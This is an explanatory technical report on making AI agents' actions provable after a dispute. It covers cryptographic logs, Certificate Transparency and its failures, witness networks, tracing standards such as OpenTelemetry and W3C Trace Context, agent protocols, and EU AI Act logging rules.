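1. The retailer encrypts the cancellation and sends it to the supplier.
2. The supplier signs a receipt for the encrypted message, which it can't read yet.
3. The retailer gives the decryption key to the third party, which publishes it with a signed confirmation.
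4. The supplier collects the key and reads the message. The retailer keeps the receipt and the confirmation as proof that the supplier could read it.

The supplier has to decide whether to sign before it knows what the message contains, so it can't refuse only the cancellations. It can still refuse to sign anything. The retailer would then withhold the key, which is fair because neither side gains anything, but the order would still stand. In later "optimistic" protocols, the third party steps in only if one side stops partway.

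The companies can avoid the problem by agreeing in their contract that a cancellation takes effect once the third party publishes it. The retailer then no longer has to prove that the supplier received it. The contract could instead require the bank to get a new signature from the retailer before each payment. The bank would then refuse to pay if a message went missing, whoever was to blame.

### Fork consistency

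Companies might also keep a shared record of their orders on one server. In 2004, Li, Krohn, Mazières and Shasha described SUNDR, a file storage system for people who don't trust the server that holds their files. Before each change, a user's computer checks what the others have done, then signs a statement listing the latest version it has seen from each user. These version numbers work much like a vector clock.

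A dishonest server can still hide one user's change from another, but it then has to hide everything the first user does afterward. Suppose the supplier runs the server and hides the cancellation from the bank. Every later statement the retailer signs will build on the cancellation, so if the bank sees one, it will notice that something is missing. This property is called fork consistency, because the server can split the history into branches but can't rejoin them undetected. Haeberlen and colleagues compare it to the limits on what PeerReview can observe.

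SUNDR doesn't need special hardware, but it doesn't prevent the first lie. If the retailer and the bank compare their copies of the record through another channel, they can discover the split at once. Otherwise, the bank may notice only that the retailer's updates have stopped appearing. If the retailer updated the record every minute, the bank would become suspicious within about a minute, but the supplier's agent could already have been paid by then, because payment takes only seconds.

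### Trusted counters

A small piece of trusted hardware can prevent equivocation. In 2007, Chun, Maniatis, Shenker and Kubiatowicz proposed attested append-only memory (A2M), a protected log that its owner can add to but can't rewrite. The hardware signs statements about what each position in the log contains, and never signs two different contents for the same position.

Two years later, Levin, Douceur, Lorch and Moscibroda reduced the trusted part to little more than a counter and a signing key. Their device, TrInc, signs a message's fingerprint together with the counter's old and new values, and the counter never goes back. If the supplier's device has signed the acknowledgement of the cancellation as number 2, a payment request would have to be number 3, and the bank could ask what number 2 was. The supplier could refuse, but it couldn't substitute another message. TrInc also reduces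 PeerReview's extra traffic, because participants no longer need to compare commitments to catch equivocation.

The other companies have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and believe that the supplier can't break into the device. They also need to know which device belongs to the supplier, because with two devices it could keep two histories. Neither A2M nor TrInc forces the supplier to record the cancellation. The supplier could still get a number for the payment request before acknowledging the cancellation.

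Smith and Tygar's 1994 design goes further by giving each company a tamper-resistant processor that keeps its vector clock. Only the recipient's processor can decrypt a message. The supplier couldn't read the cancellation without its processor raising the retailer's counter to 2, and the processor would attach that 2 to the payment request. The supplier could leave the cancellation unopened, but then its contents couldn't have influenced the request. The processors also keep the vector clocks secret, because a manager might otherwise identify a whistleblower by noticing whose counter had changed.

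Two dishonest companies could bypass the processors by telephoning each other. The design also requires every company to send all its messages through hardware it doesn't fully control, which competing companies may be reluctant to accept.

### Nonrepudiation for agents

Security researchers use the term nonrepudiation for evidence that stops someone from credibly denying what they did. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, extend the idea to agents. Their definition starts with a list of the kinds of action that an agent must account for, such as tool calls and messages. For each such action, the record has to provide three guarantees:

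- Existence: nobody can deny that the action took place or that this agent performed it.
- Content: nobody can change the inputs and outputs recorded at the time.
- Order: nobody can move the action to a different place in the session.

Signed commitments provide much of this for messages that reach another company. The bank can prove that the supplier's key signed a payment request for $480,000, and which position the supplier gave it. The supplier can't change any of this later without contradicting the bank's copy. But it can choose a false position before it signs, as it does when it acknowledges the cancellation late. The content guarantee also covers only what the agent logged, since nobody can count on a language model to give the same output if they run it again.

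Keita and Homan also require a strict form of completeness, in which no listed action can take effect before the record has an entry for it. Telling an agent to log its own actions doesn't satisfy this, because a fault or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. Their system, K-Veritas, intercepts each tool call and commits it to the record before allowing it to proceed. An independent service holds the signing key and receives only fingerprints. The record also names the agent behind each action, including any helpers it started, so an operator can't later blame a different agent.

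In the dispute, the list would have to include receiving messages as well as sending them, or the supplier's record could be complete by this definition and still omit the cancellation. Keita and Homan also acknowledge that software alone can't defeat someone who controls the operating system, as the supplier does on its own machines.

A signature also can't show what anyone intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that a key's holder signed something, which existing methods can provide, from proof that a person understood and wanted the particular result. The second is still an open problem for agents, because the model's reasoning, which leads from a person's instruction to the final action, leaves no cryptographic record. To solve it, a company would need a person to approve important actions, or a formal proof that they fall within the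 original instruction, rather than more cryptography.

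## Public append-only logs and how they have failed, from 2013

Two signed entries with the same number prove that a company equivocated, but only if someone compares them. Engineers first built a large-scale system to do this for website certificates.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a website. Browsers trust certain companies, known as certificate authorities, to sign certificates. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Someone who holds a false certificate for a site can impersonate it to any user whose traffic they can intercept. The sites' owners had no reliable way to find out that these certificates existed, because nobody kept a public list of issued certificates.

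According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the DigiNotar break-in motivated Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs. Google engineers designed it, and the IETF, which develops internet standards, published the specification in 2013. The logs let a site's owner discover a false certificate, but they don't prevent an authority from issuing one.

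### One certificate, from request to browser

Suppose the retailer in the dispute wants a certificate for its online shop:

1. The retailer applies to a certificate authority, which checks that the retailer controls the shop's address.
2. The authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed promise to include it. The technical name for this promise is a signed certificate timestamp.
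4. The authority puts the promises into the final certificate and gives it to the retailer.
5. Each log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay, and publishes a checkpoint that covers it. In the original design the delay is normally 24 hours.
6. Monitors download the new entries, recalculate the root and compare it with the checkpoint. They alert the retailer to every certificate for its address, and the retailer can tell whether it asked for that certificate.
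7. When a customer visits the shop, the browser checks the promises and rejects the certificate if there are too few.

According to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021), in 2021 Chrome and Apple required each certificate to have at least one promise from a log they still approved. They also required two to five promises, depending on the certificate's lifetime, from logs they had approved when the authority issued it. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy doesn't forbid authorities to issue unlogged certificates, but those certificates don't work in current versions of Chrome.

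The browser accepts a promise because the certificate may go into use before the log has added it to the tree. A day's delay is tolerable for a certificate that lasts for months. In the dispute, the bank paid 0.8 seconds after receiving the supplier's request, so logging the request by the next day would have been far too late to inform its decision.

### Split views

Suppose a log's operator wants to help someone impersonate the shop. The operator builds two trees that are identical up to entry 1,000,000. The next entry is the false certificate in one tree and something harmless in the other. The operator shows the first tree to the victim and the second to the monitors.

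Every proof succeeds. The victim can confirm that the false certificate is in the log, because the inclusion proof leads to the root in the victim's checkpoint. The monitors recalculate the root of the harmless tree and find that it matches their checkpoint. As both trees grow, the operator can also prove that each new checkpoint extends the previous one in the same tree. These proofs can't reveal the split, because none compares the two trees.

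Two signed checkpoints with the same log size but different roots would immediately prove that the operator had shown the victim and the monitors different versions of the log. To avoid detection, the operator therefore has to prevent them from ever comparing checkpoints, just as a dishonest server in SUNDR has to keep the users it has deceived from seeing each other's updates.

Under the 2013 specification, clients were expected to "gossip", meaning exchange the checkpoints they had seen, with the details left to a later document. An IETF working group drafted one, but the draft lapsed in 2018 without becoming a standard. Privacy was a major obstacle. A browser normally holds only the promises and has to ask the log for an inclusion proof to connect a promise to a checkpoint. The request reveals to the log's operator which site the user visited, and sharing the promises with strangers reveals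 the same thing to them. Gossip also needed websites or other intermediaries to store and pass on the data, mostly for other people's benefit. Even with their help, an attacker who controlled the victim's connection could block the exchange.

Chrome does something more limited. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a central monitor that checks whether logs are available, include the certificates they promised to include, and remain consistent. Chrome also audits some of the promises that its users' browsers receive. In March 2025, Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team wrote in a reply to *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) that this auditing was regularly producing reports of violations at two DigiCert logs. These checks can catch a log that breaks its promises, but users have to rely on Google to run them.

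### How many witnesses would have to lie?

Witnesses make split views harder without involving users. A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the operator submits a new checkpoint, the witness requests a consistency proof and countersigns only if the new log extends the old one. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that witnesses don't examine the entries, so the same witness can serve logs of certificates, software or almost anything else.

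One countersignature shows only that the witness that signed has seen a single growing history. Another witness may have seen a different one, so clients can require countersignatures from at least *k* of *n* known witnesses.

To maintain two histories, the operator needs *k* countersignatures on each, or 2*k* in total. An honest witness signs only one history, while a dishonest witness can sign both. If *f* witnesses are dishonest, the operator can collect at most (*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f* countersignatures. A split view therefore requires

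*f* ≥ 2*k* − *n*.

A higher threshold makes the attack harder, but it also takes fewer offline witnesses to stop clients from accepting new checkpoints. With 15 witnesses, the choices include:

| Countersignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Offline witnesses that would block the log |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 |

This calculation assumes that the victim and the monitors both require countersignatures from the same list of witnesses. If the monitors accept checkpoints without countersignatures, the operator can have honest witnesses countersign the victim's version of the log and give the monitors a different one.

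The number of witnesses can also overstate their independence. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which run open-source software on open-source hardware. But a single Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so Transparency.dev counts all 15 as one "reputational unit". Anyone who could corrupt the team's software updates might gain control of all 15 at once, although the updates go into a public log where outsiders could find the change.

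Witnesses were still at an early stage in 2026. In April, Google listed development and staging witnesses, but its production witness was not yet ready. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, from an independent operator, described a similar situation in June. Sigsum, a project for logging signatures, was further ahead, and its tools already had a built-in policy that relied on production logs and witnesses.

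Browsers don't require witnesses for today's certificates, but Chrome plans to require countersignatures on their successors, Merkle Tree Certificates. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes how the authority signs the root of a tree that may cover millions of certificates. The browser receives a short proof that the site's certificate is in the tree, so an authority can't issue a certificate without logging it.

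Chrome would also require a countersignature from a mirror, a separate organization that keeps a copy of the authority's log, according to *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (DeBlasio, 2026). The authority would then need the help of one dishonest mirror to hide a certificate from monitors. Chrome plans to start with public certificates in early 2027. It expects the authorities to run mirrors for one another, at least at first, because few organizations have had much incentive to run logs.

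### Twenty-three log failures

Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen were fatal to the logs involved.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
| Certificates promised but never added | 6 | 6 |
| Lost data or an inconsistent entry | 2 | 2 |
| Certificates added too late | 5 | 0 |
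| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Compromised signing key | 1 | 1 |

The inconsistent checkpoints come closest to equivocation, but Ayer attributes them to accidents. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log, and in 2017 an operator botched a recovery. In 2020 an operator connected a test log to the storage of a working one, and two logs failed. An outsider would have seen the same kind of evidence if the operators had been lying.

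None of the known causes on Ayer's list is deliberate deception by an operator, but four causes are unknown. This is some evidence that operators behave honestly when many people check their logs. However, the list includes only failures that somebody noticed, and a split view aimed at a single victim would be among the hardest to notice.

### Lost and late entries

On June 30, 2021, the monitor Cert Spotter calculated a root for the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. The root didn't match the log's signed checkpoint. Ayer, who runs Cert Spotter, traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. Ayer calculated the entry's correct fingerprint, flipped its bits one at a time, and found that one of the resulting values fitted the tree. The likely cause was a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

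DigiCert couldn't repair the log because correcting the fingerprint would have changed the root and contradicted the signed checkpoint, and nobody can construct a certificate to match a given wrong fingerprint. DigiCert made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Websites kept working because their certificates also carried promises from other logs. In May 2023, a single flipped bit also ended another DigiCert log, Nessie 2024.

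If a company's only log failed this way during a legal dispute, the other side would probably allege tampering. The proofs fail in the same way whether a cosmic ray or an employee changed the entry. Ayer could identify the accident because the certificate was available and the difference was exactly one bit.

Databases can also lose much more than one bit. In October 2022, Chrome retired more Yeti logs after database failures that DeBlasio (2022) calls unrecoverable in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*.

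Late entries are less serious, but they give a false certificate more time to go unnoticed. On October 16, 2016, Google's Aviator log took up to 26.2 hours to add new certificates, instead of its usual 1.5. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, blames a surge of submissions from a few busy customers and flood protection that didn't activate when it should have. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team noted that the delay could have hidden a certificate for only about 2.2 hours beyond the 24-hour limit. He still saw a case for removing the log, partly to show that Chrome didn't favor Google's own logs. Others argued that a zero-tolerance policy would discourage organizations from running logs.

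Logs have continued to miss deadlines. In October 2024, Sectigo's Sabre 2025h1 log was running about 28 hours behind (Ayer, 2024, *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*). It missed the deadline again in February 2025 for at least several hundred certificates (DeBlasio, 2025, *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations*).

Logs promise to add a certificate before they have added it, which caused these delays and many of the cases where a promised certificate was never added. Ayer recommends that a log return a promise only after it has signed and stored a checkpoint that covers the certificate. Ayer estimates that this change, together with simpler storage and better protection against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

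Newer logs partly do this. Their promises normally include the entry's position in the log, so the log has to assign the position before it replies. In a discussion of DeBlasio (2025), *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, one engineer asked whether this meant the allowed delay should be zero. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) wrote that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, planned to shut down its last logs of the original design in February 2026. The newer design still depends on correct software. In September 2025, IPng Networks retired a new log after a bug put incorrect data into two entries.

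Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a log missed its deadline because they don't know whether it sent a particular message. In *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, Ayer (2026) found entries that a log had apparently added too late. The operator replied that it had never sent the promises for those entries, and Chrome's deadline applies only to promises that a log has issued. A customer who had received one of these promises could have disproved the operator's claim by producing it, but otherwise outsiders had no way to check the claim.

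### An exposed key

On May 2, 2020, attackers used a flaw in Salt, a tool for managing servers, to break into DigiCert's CT2 log. They could have requested the log's signing key. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, doubted that they had, because they made no effort to hide and were using the servers to run other services. But DigiCert couldn't prove that the key was safe, so it assumed the attackers had it and made the log read-only the next day. DigiCert had planned to stop the log from signing on May 1 but postponed this after feedback from the industry (DigiCert, 2020).

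Someone with the key could have signed promises for certificates that never entered the log, and dated them before the break-in. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) explains that Chrome still counted the log's earlier promises toward the number each certificate needed, because rejecting them all would have caused millions of certificates to fail. Every certificate also needed a promise from a log that Chrome still trusted, so a thief with only this key couldn't have made an unlogged certificate acceptable. O'Brien writes that Chrome can't distinguish accidents from deliberate misbehavior, and treats nearly all log incidents as if they were intentional.

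Using several logs works only if their keys don't all fail together. Most Certificate Transparency logs sign with P-256, one of the schemes that came under suspicion in December 2026. If P-256 is broken, an attacker might be able to forge promises from several logs without stealing any keys. Copies of entries and checkpoints that monitors saved beforehand would still be useful. The countersignatures in Chrome's planned system will use ML-DSA, a post-quantum scheme.

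### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A log can work correctly and still not alert anyone to a problem. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. The service translates website names into network addresses for millions of devices. Someone who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept the traffic, could have impersonated the service to devices that trusted Fina.

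The certificates were in public logs, but the first public report that Cloudflare lists was a Hacker News post on September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. People then sent Cloudflare two reports through its security reporting program, and staff misjudged both. The company began to investigate on September 3, after another report on a public mailing list. Fina had already revoked nine of the certificates, some within minutes of issuing them, and revoked the other three on September 4.

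Cloudflare had less excuse than most, because it runs a monitor that warns customers about false certificates. It identified three mistakes of its own. The monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare hadn't built good enough filters for the alerts, and it has too many certificates for staff to review every alert by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it also hadn't turned them on for all its domains.

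Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal tests, entered the wrong address by mistake, and destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify that the keys had been destroyed, but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It also considered the discovery lucky, because most DNS programs, unlike browsers, don't require logging. The certificates could have worked with those programs even if Fina had kept them out of the logs.

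A company paid to watch the logs may still miss certificates. In 2019, Bingyu Li and colleagues tested five monitoring services on about three million certificates from 6,000 websites. None of the services guaranteed a complete list of a site's certificates, and for some sites even their combined results were probably incomplete. Website owners monitoring the logs themselves would have had to process about five million records a day.

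Monitors can also fall behind. From October 30, 2024, performance problems left the widely used service crt.sh far behind on new entries, according to its operator's message in *Backlog on monitored logs ?*. Cloudflare relied on crt.sh when it investigated Fina.

### Rekor and SCITT

Other projects apply the same method beyond certificates. Sigstore, which began in 2021, helps software developers sign their programs. Its public log, Rekor, records the signatures along with the programs' fingerprints. Users can check that the signature on a download is in the log, and developers can watch for signatures made in their names. If someone takes over a developer's account and signs a malicious update, the developer may discover it from the log entry.

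The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has produced a more general framework. In SCITT, a company signs a statement about, for example, a program's components or the result of an inspection. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks it against its own published rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed proof of inclusion. The company can then pass on the statement and the proof, and the recipient can verify both without contacting the service.

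SCITT calls the proof a "receipt", but it shows only that the service logged the statement, not that the statement is true or that a message reached its intended recipient. The supplier could register a false statement that it never received the cancellation and still get a valid receipt. The log would still keep a record of what the supplier said, making the statement hard to withdraw later.

### Who would refuse an unlogged action?

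Certificate Transparency works largely because browsers enforce it. In March 2023, certificate authorities issued more than 150,000 certificates with invalid promises, and Safari and Chrome rejected them, according to SSLMate. A website whose customers can't connect will quickly replace its certificate. Enforcement can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In May 2022, Chrome retired some logs too early, and users saw errors on some websites.

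Nothing comparable yet forces companies to log what their agents do. In February 2026, Zhang wrote that nobody had applied transparency logs to agents' actions, though several later proposals for agents use such logs. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili examined the documentation of eleven commonly used agent-tracing products and found no cryptographic way to detect changes to stored records in any of them.

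Like the browser, the bank's agent could refuse to pay unless the supplier's request came with proof that the request was in the supplier's log, under a checkpoint that enough witnesses had countersigned. If the companies used three witnesses and required two countersignatures, the supplier could show the retailer a different history only if at least one witness was dishonest.

The supplier could still request payment without logging the cancellation. The retailer would have to notice the omission, as a website's owner has to notice a false certificate, and would have had only 1.8 seconds to do so before the supplier requested payment. It would be safer if the retailer published the cancellation in a log that the bank's agent had to check before paying.

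A few browser makers control how most people reach websites, so certificate authorities have little choice but to comply. A bank that imposed such a rule alone might lose customers to one that didn't. Payment networks and large marketplaces are better placed to impose one, because many companies depend on them. But they could refuse only actions that reach them. If an agent deletes its own company's files, no outsider can demand a log entry first.

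### Confidential, numerous and branching records

Some companies have objected to logging their certificates, even though certificates are public by nature. Customers used to ask DigiCert to keep certificates that contained confidential website names out of the logs. DigiCert planned to end this option on June 1, 2026, and told these customers to use private certificates instead. Far more companies would object to publishing their agents' messages.

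A company can publish an entry's fingerprint and keep the contents private. It should include a random value in the fingerprint, because otherwise a competitor could guess a short message, such as the cancellation of a particular order, and check the guess. But fingerprints make monitoring harder. Cloudflare could have recognized a false certificate because it could read the address, but the retailer could find its cancellation among the supplier's fingerprints only if the supplier had given it the random value. Other people would see only meaningless numbers and the times they appeared.

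Volume is another obstacle. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that one certificate log covering half a year takes up more than 1,100 gigabytes, and that its operators had to find somewhere to keep it after it closed. An agent can produce many events in the time it takes to issue one certificate. Companies could make the public part much smaller by keeping their own logs and sending only the checkpoints to witnesses.

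Sharing a witness also reduces precision. IPng Networks limits its testing witness to ten requests a second. At that rate, a witness shared equally by 4,000 companies could countersign each company's log about once every seven minutes. The dispute took six seconds, so the supplier could rewrite its log before the next countersignature. Only a signed commitment sent with the payment request would expose the change.

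*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why an ordinary transparency log doesn't work for conversations between people and chatbots. The conversations are private. Users can edit old questions and delete conversations, so the record doesn't only grow at the end. Conversations also branch, since a user can go back and ask for a different answer. Two different histories of a certificate log suggest that its operator is dishonest, but two branches of a conversation may both be genuine.

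The Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT) system links the questions and answers in each branch in a hash chain. One Merkle tree combines the ends of a conversation's branches, and another combines all the conversations in the user's account. The user and the provider both sign the final root. When the user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces its root with a marker that depends on the old root. The user's devices exchange signed roots, so they can detect and prove it if the provider shows a phone and a laptop incompatible versions of the account. In a prototype test with 21 kilobytes of text, the security data added 0.9 percent to storage.

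The privacy objection also applies directly to agents. Branching may be less of a problem, because an ordinary append-only log can record branches if each entry includes a reference to the one it continues from. An agent that tries three plans and abandons two adds entries for all three. Deletion is harder, although a company can often erase an entry's contents and keep its fingerprint.

VCT also benefits from the fact that all the devices that compare roots belong to one user, so they can share private information freely. In a dispute, the retailer, the supplier and the bank would have no common account, and each would want to hide most of its log from the other two. If the supplier's agent drafted several payment requests before it sent one, the bank would need proof of which draft it received, but the supplier would probably want to keep the other drafts private.

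## What AI agents record and what the law requires

Few companies keep witnessed logs of their agents. An investigator is more likely to find traces, which engineers use to follow a request through many programs and see where it failed or slowed down. Google described an early tracing system, Dapper, in 2010. Tracing products passed identifiers in incompatible ways, so a trace could break when a request moved between products. In 2020 the W3C, which sets standards for the web, adopted a common format for these identifiers.

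### One identifier for the whole request

Under W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the sender adds a short line called "traceparent" to a web request. Besides a version number, the line contains:

- a trace ID of 32 characters, preferably random, which stays the same as one request leads to others
- a parent ID of 16 characters, which identifies the sender's current operation
- a flag showing whether the sender may have recorded the operation

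Many tracing products work with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that calls each recorded operation a span. According to OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, a span includes a name, start and finish times, and the ID of its parent span. When the supplier receives the retailer's order, its software starts a new span, copies the trace ID and names the retailer's span as the parent. It then sends the same trace ID and its own span's ID to the bank with the payment request. Anyone who searches all three sets of records for the trace ID should find the order, the payment request and the payment, even if the companies' clocks are set to different times.

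A trace contains less information about the sequence of events than a vector clock does. Each span normally has one parent, so the records form a tree. In the dispute, the order, payment request and payment are on one branch, in that sequence, and the cancellation is on another. The tree doesn't show that the supplier received the cancellation before it requested payment. The supplier's timestamps do, because they come from a single clock. But the bank receives only the trace ID and the parent ID, so its records don't show the cancellation.

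Many companies also save money by recording only a sample of their traces. W3C gives the example of recording one in 100. If the retailer, the supplier and the bank each did this independently, only about one order in a million would appear in all three companies' records. The flag lets later companies follow the first one's choice. W3C treats it as a recommendation, because the receiver may lack the capacity to record everything or may not trust the sender.

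### Where the trace stops

W3C allows a company that receives a request from outside to restart the request's trace with a new ID, so that outsiders can't connect separate requests. It calls this privacy risk theoretical, though, and wants tracing vendors to keep restarts to a minimum.

Security advice often favors starting a new trace over continuing one received from outside. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* warns that attackers can send forged trace IDs, and suggests ignoring or cleaning up IDs from untrusted sources. It also says companies may not want to send their own IDs to outsiders, because the IDs can reveal how their systems work. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* tells companies not to accept any trace values from clients outside their trust boundary.

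Datadog, another monitoring company, offers three settings. "Continue", the default, keeps the incoming ID. "Restart" creates a new trace with a link to the old one, and "ignore" creates a new trace without a link. Suppose the retailer sends the order and the cancellation under trace ID A. The supplier requests payment while handling the order, and the bank keeps whatever ID it receives. The supplier's setting then determines which records share an ID:

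| Supplier's setting | Retailer's order and cancellation | Supplier's receipt of order and payment request | Supplier's receipt of cancellation | Bank's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | A | A | A | A |
| Restart | A | B, linked to A | C, linked to A | B |
| Ignore | A | B | C | B |

With "restart", only the supplier's records contain the links. If the supplier withholds them, the retailer and the bank can't connect the order to the payment by trace ID. With "ignore", even the supplier's records don't connect the cancellation to the payment this way, and the investigator has to match messages by order number or content.

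A shared trace ID is also weak evidence when someone may be lying. The IDs carry no signature, so the supplier could attach any ID, including one copied from an unrelated order. The IDs help an investigator find records but don't show that the records are true.

### What an agent's trace leaves out

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover how to record creating an agent, calling one, and using a tool. When a program calls an agent, the conventions always require only two details: the type of operation and the AI provider. They require others, such as the agent's ID and the requested model, only if those apply or are available. The conventions are unfinished. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release there by August 21.

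The most serious gap in the records for an investigator is usually the model's input. Recording the model's instructions, the messages sent to it and its answers is optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that they may contain sensitive data. A company that records them may shorten them. In the dispute, the supplier's log might show that the cancellation arrived at its server but not whether it reached the model. An investigator could not then tell from the log whether the supplier's agent read the cancellation and requested payment anyway or acted on an old copy of the order.

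The trace may contain indirect evidence. OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend recording how many tokens (small pieces of text) are in each input to the model. If the count didn't rise after the cancellation arrived, the software may have left the cancellation out of the input. The conventions also recommend recording the ID of the model's response, which the investigator could use to find the same call in the vendor's log.

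The model's version and settings may be missing too. Some vendors let customers request a model by a general name that can later refer to a newer version. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the name of the model that actually responded, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It makes the list of tools available to the agent optional because the list can be long. Without these details, an investigator who tests the supplier's agent a month later may be testing a different system.

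Traces also contain little information about authority. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, points out that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorized it or under what limits. If the supplier argues that the retailer's agent had no right to cancel, a standard trace won't settle the dispute. The investigator would need a record of the agent's permissions when it canceled.

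Helper agents create another gap in the record. A trace can show that the supplier's agent called a helper, but if another company runs the helper, that company's records hold the helper's actions, possibly under a new trace ID. Some systems also create and delete helpers so quickly that giving each one a lasting identity is impractical.

### Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, can carry the W3C identifiers with its messages. This practice is documented so that different programs put the identifiers in the same place, but companies are not required to send them.

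In other respects, the protocol's July 2026 version gives investigators less information. Servers could previously give a client a session ID, which could later help investigators group its requests. The new version drops sessions so that any server can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to connect several calls now issues its own identifier and has the model pass it back.

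The new version also begins to phase out the protocol's logging feature, which lets tool servers send log messages to clients, though it will keep working for at least twelve months. The list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) advises developers to write ordinary local logs or use OpenTelemetry instead, and the Model Context Protocol guide for Python developers confirms that the protocol itself has no replacement for the feature. Each company will therefore have more freedom to decide what to record.

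Retries have also become harder to recognize. If a connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to send the request again under a new ID. One order may then look like two in the tool server's records, unless the buyer's software added an order number.

Agent2Agent, the protocol for messages between agents, gives each job a task ID and each message its own ID. If the retailer's order were a task, the cancellation would include that task's ID, and the supplier's agent would reply with the task's new status or an error. The retailer could save the reply as evidence that the cancellation had arrived. But the protocol doesn't require the supplier to sign the reply, so the supplier could later deny sending it.

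Agent2Agent also lets agents cooperate without revealing their memory, reasoning or tools to one another. This makes it practical for competing companies, but the retailer's copy of the exchange would not show what the supplier's agent did between receiving the cancellation and requesting payment.

### How long the records last

Records may also be deleted before an investigator looks for them. In 2025, OpenAI kept logs of business customers' model calls for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Amazon's tracing service, X-Ray, kept traces for 30 days, and Microsoft's Application Insights kept most data for 90 days unless the customer chose otherwise.

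Financial records usually last longer. US banks generally have to keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more for five years. If the bank in the dispute were American and the retailer complained after four months, the bank would still have its record of the $480,000 payment, but the supplier's trace and the model vendor's log of the decision to request the payment might already be gone.

### The information an incident report needs

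Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for deciding what to keep. They argue that existing incident reports rely too much on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. Their framework groups the possible causes of an incident into three kinds:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data.
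- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as malicious instructions hidden in text that the agent reads.
- Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handles a task, such as misunderstanding a request.

Three explanations fit the sequence of seven events in the dispute. The supplier might have instructed its agent to request payment as soon as possible after every order. A slow ordering system might have shown the agent that the order was still active. Or the agent might have misread the cancellation as a question about delivery.

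To tell such explanations apart, Ezell and colleagues call for activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Investigators might find the misreading in an activity log and the instruction in the system's documentation. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers retain this information and give it to investigators on request. The framework is a proposal, so a company can refuse unless a law or contract requires it to comply.

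### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for screening job applicants, judging people's credit and managing critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help identify risks and let companies monitor the systems once they are in use.

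The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years. National authorities can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons, and deployers must cooperate with the authorities.

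The duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so a retailer using a high-risk system would not have to obtain its supplier's logs. The Act does require a provider to have a written agreement on the information and technical access it needs from any company that supplies tools or components for its system. That requirement might apply to a model vendor, but it wouldn't apply to an independent company on the other side of a deal.

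The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

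An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

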